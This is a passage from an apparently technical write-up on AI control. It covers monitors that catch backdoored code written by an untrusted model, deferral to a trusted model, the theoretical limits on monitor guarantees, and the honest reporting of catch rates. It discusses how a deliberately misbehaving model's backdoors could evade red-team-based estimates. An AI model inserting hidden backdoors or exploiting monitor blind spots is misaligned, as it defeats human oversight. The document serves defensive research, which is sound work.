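A related result suggests that the difficulty is fundamental for general programs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who has to recognise, while a function is running, the input that triggers its backdoor. If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chances depend essentially on the VC dimension of the class of functions. Under a cryptographic assumption, however, no efficient defence works for the whole class of polynomial-size circuits, which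 can represent any reasonably fast computation on inputs of a fixed size. A monitor that reads short exercises has a different task and may do well in practice, but a general proof of its reliability looks unlikely.

The assumption about feedback also fails. In the sequential results, the learner improves by seeing its mistakes, but an operator who accepts a backdoored answer usually doesn't find out. Goel et al. and Blanchard et al. give guarantees for a learner that doesn't see the label after abstaining, but these don't cover deferral, where the missing labels are those of the accepted answers.

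The assumption of a clean reference sample holds only partly, since supposedly honest answers from the untrusted model could already contain backdoors. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that outliers hidden in a reference set often make a detector raise too few alarms. In the ROC example, if 5% of the reference answers were backdoored, the threshold would rise until only 2.8% of clean answers exceeded it. The catch rate would fall from 57% to 46% (computed).

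The number of clean answers needed to set a threshold is also far from enough to learn their full distribution. According to Edelman and Goel, a simple attempt to estimate the quantities that Goel and colleagues use would need a number of samples that grows like *T* raised to a multiple of *d*.

An operator could get the required unlabelled test set by collecting answers into batches, or by rechecking each day's answers later. But the monitors described so far score each answer separately against a fixed threshold. They don't run Rejectron or the sequential algorithms, so the guarantees wouldn't apply to them even if every assumption held.

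The same code can be an accidental bug or a deliberate backdoor, so the assumption that labels don't change between training and testing needs a small adjustment. Labelling every hidden fault the same way solves this, though some accidental bugs would then count as faults to catch.

The theory is more realistic about the adversary, which can choose any number of inputs, however unusual. Other guarantees hold only if each attack changes the input by no more than a stated amount. Under that condition, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, derived an upper bound on adversarial error that covers untried attacks. An untrusted model writes its whole answer, so no such limit on changes applies to it.

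### Why deferral loses less than abstention

Theories of abstention usually treat a needless rejection as a lost answer or assign it a fixed penalty. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) proves an upper bound on the loss for the second approach. When the test inputs differ from the training inputs, the bound rises by the penalty for one abstention times the total variation distance between the two distributions.

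A needless deferral loses only the difference between the two models' solve rates, which is 0.3 of a solved task in the earlier example, while a needless rejection loses 0.8. If the distance were 0.1, the extra term would be 0.03 with deferral instead of 0.08. Deferral also helps if an adversary makes the monitor flag everything, because a system that defers would still solve 50% of tasks, while one that rejects flagged answers would solve none.

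For the same reason, the result from Al Makdah and colleagues applies only partly to usefulness. A larger rejection region always raises their nominal error, but deferring more answers can increase usefulness, as shown earlier.

### How to state a measured safety figure

An accurate summary of the result would be "With the threshold set for 5% false alarms on these tasks, the monitor caught 57 of 100 backdoored answers, which a red team wrote using the ten kinds of fault listed here. This result sets no lower limit on the catch rate for other kinds of fault." Saying "the system is 57% safe" would overstate the result.

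The list should give the number of answers and the catch rate for each kind of fault, because the pooled figure depends on the mix. If the rates range from 24% to 90%, readers can see that an eleventh kind might be far from 57%. If all eleven kinds were random draws from the same population, the new one would have at most a 1 in 11 chance of a true catch rate below all the others. The faults of a model that misbehaves on purpose aren't random draws from the red team's population, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

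Only deferral that ignores the suspicion score is guaranteed to stop a minimum share of every kind of fault on average. Deferring a random 20% of answers would stop, on average, 20% of backdoors of any kind and lose 6 solved tasks per 100 at the assumed solve rates (computed). An operator who adds random deferral to a monitor can report that 20% as a guaranteed minimum, separately from the measured catch rate.

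The usefulness figure needs a similar label because it describes honest work on the tested tasks. A misbehaving model's clean answers might receive different scores from a well-behaved model's, which would change the false-alarm rate.
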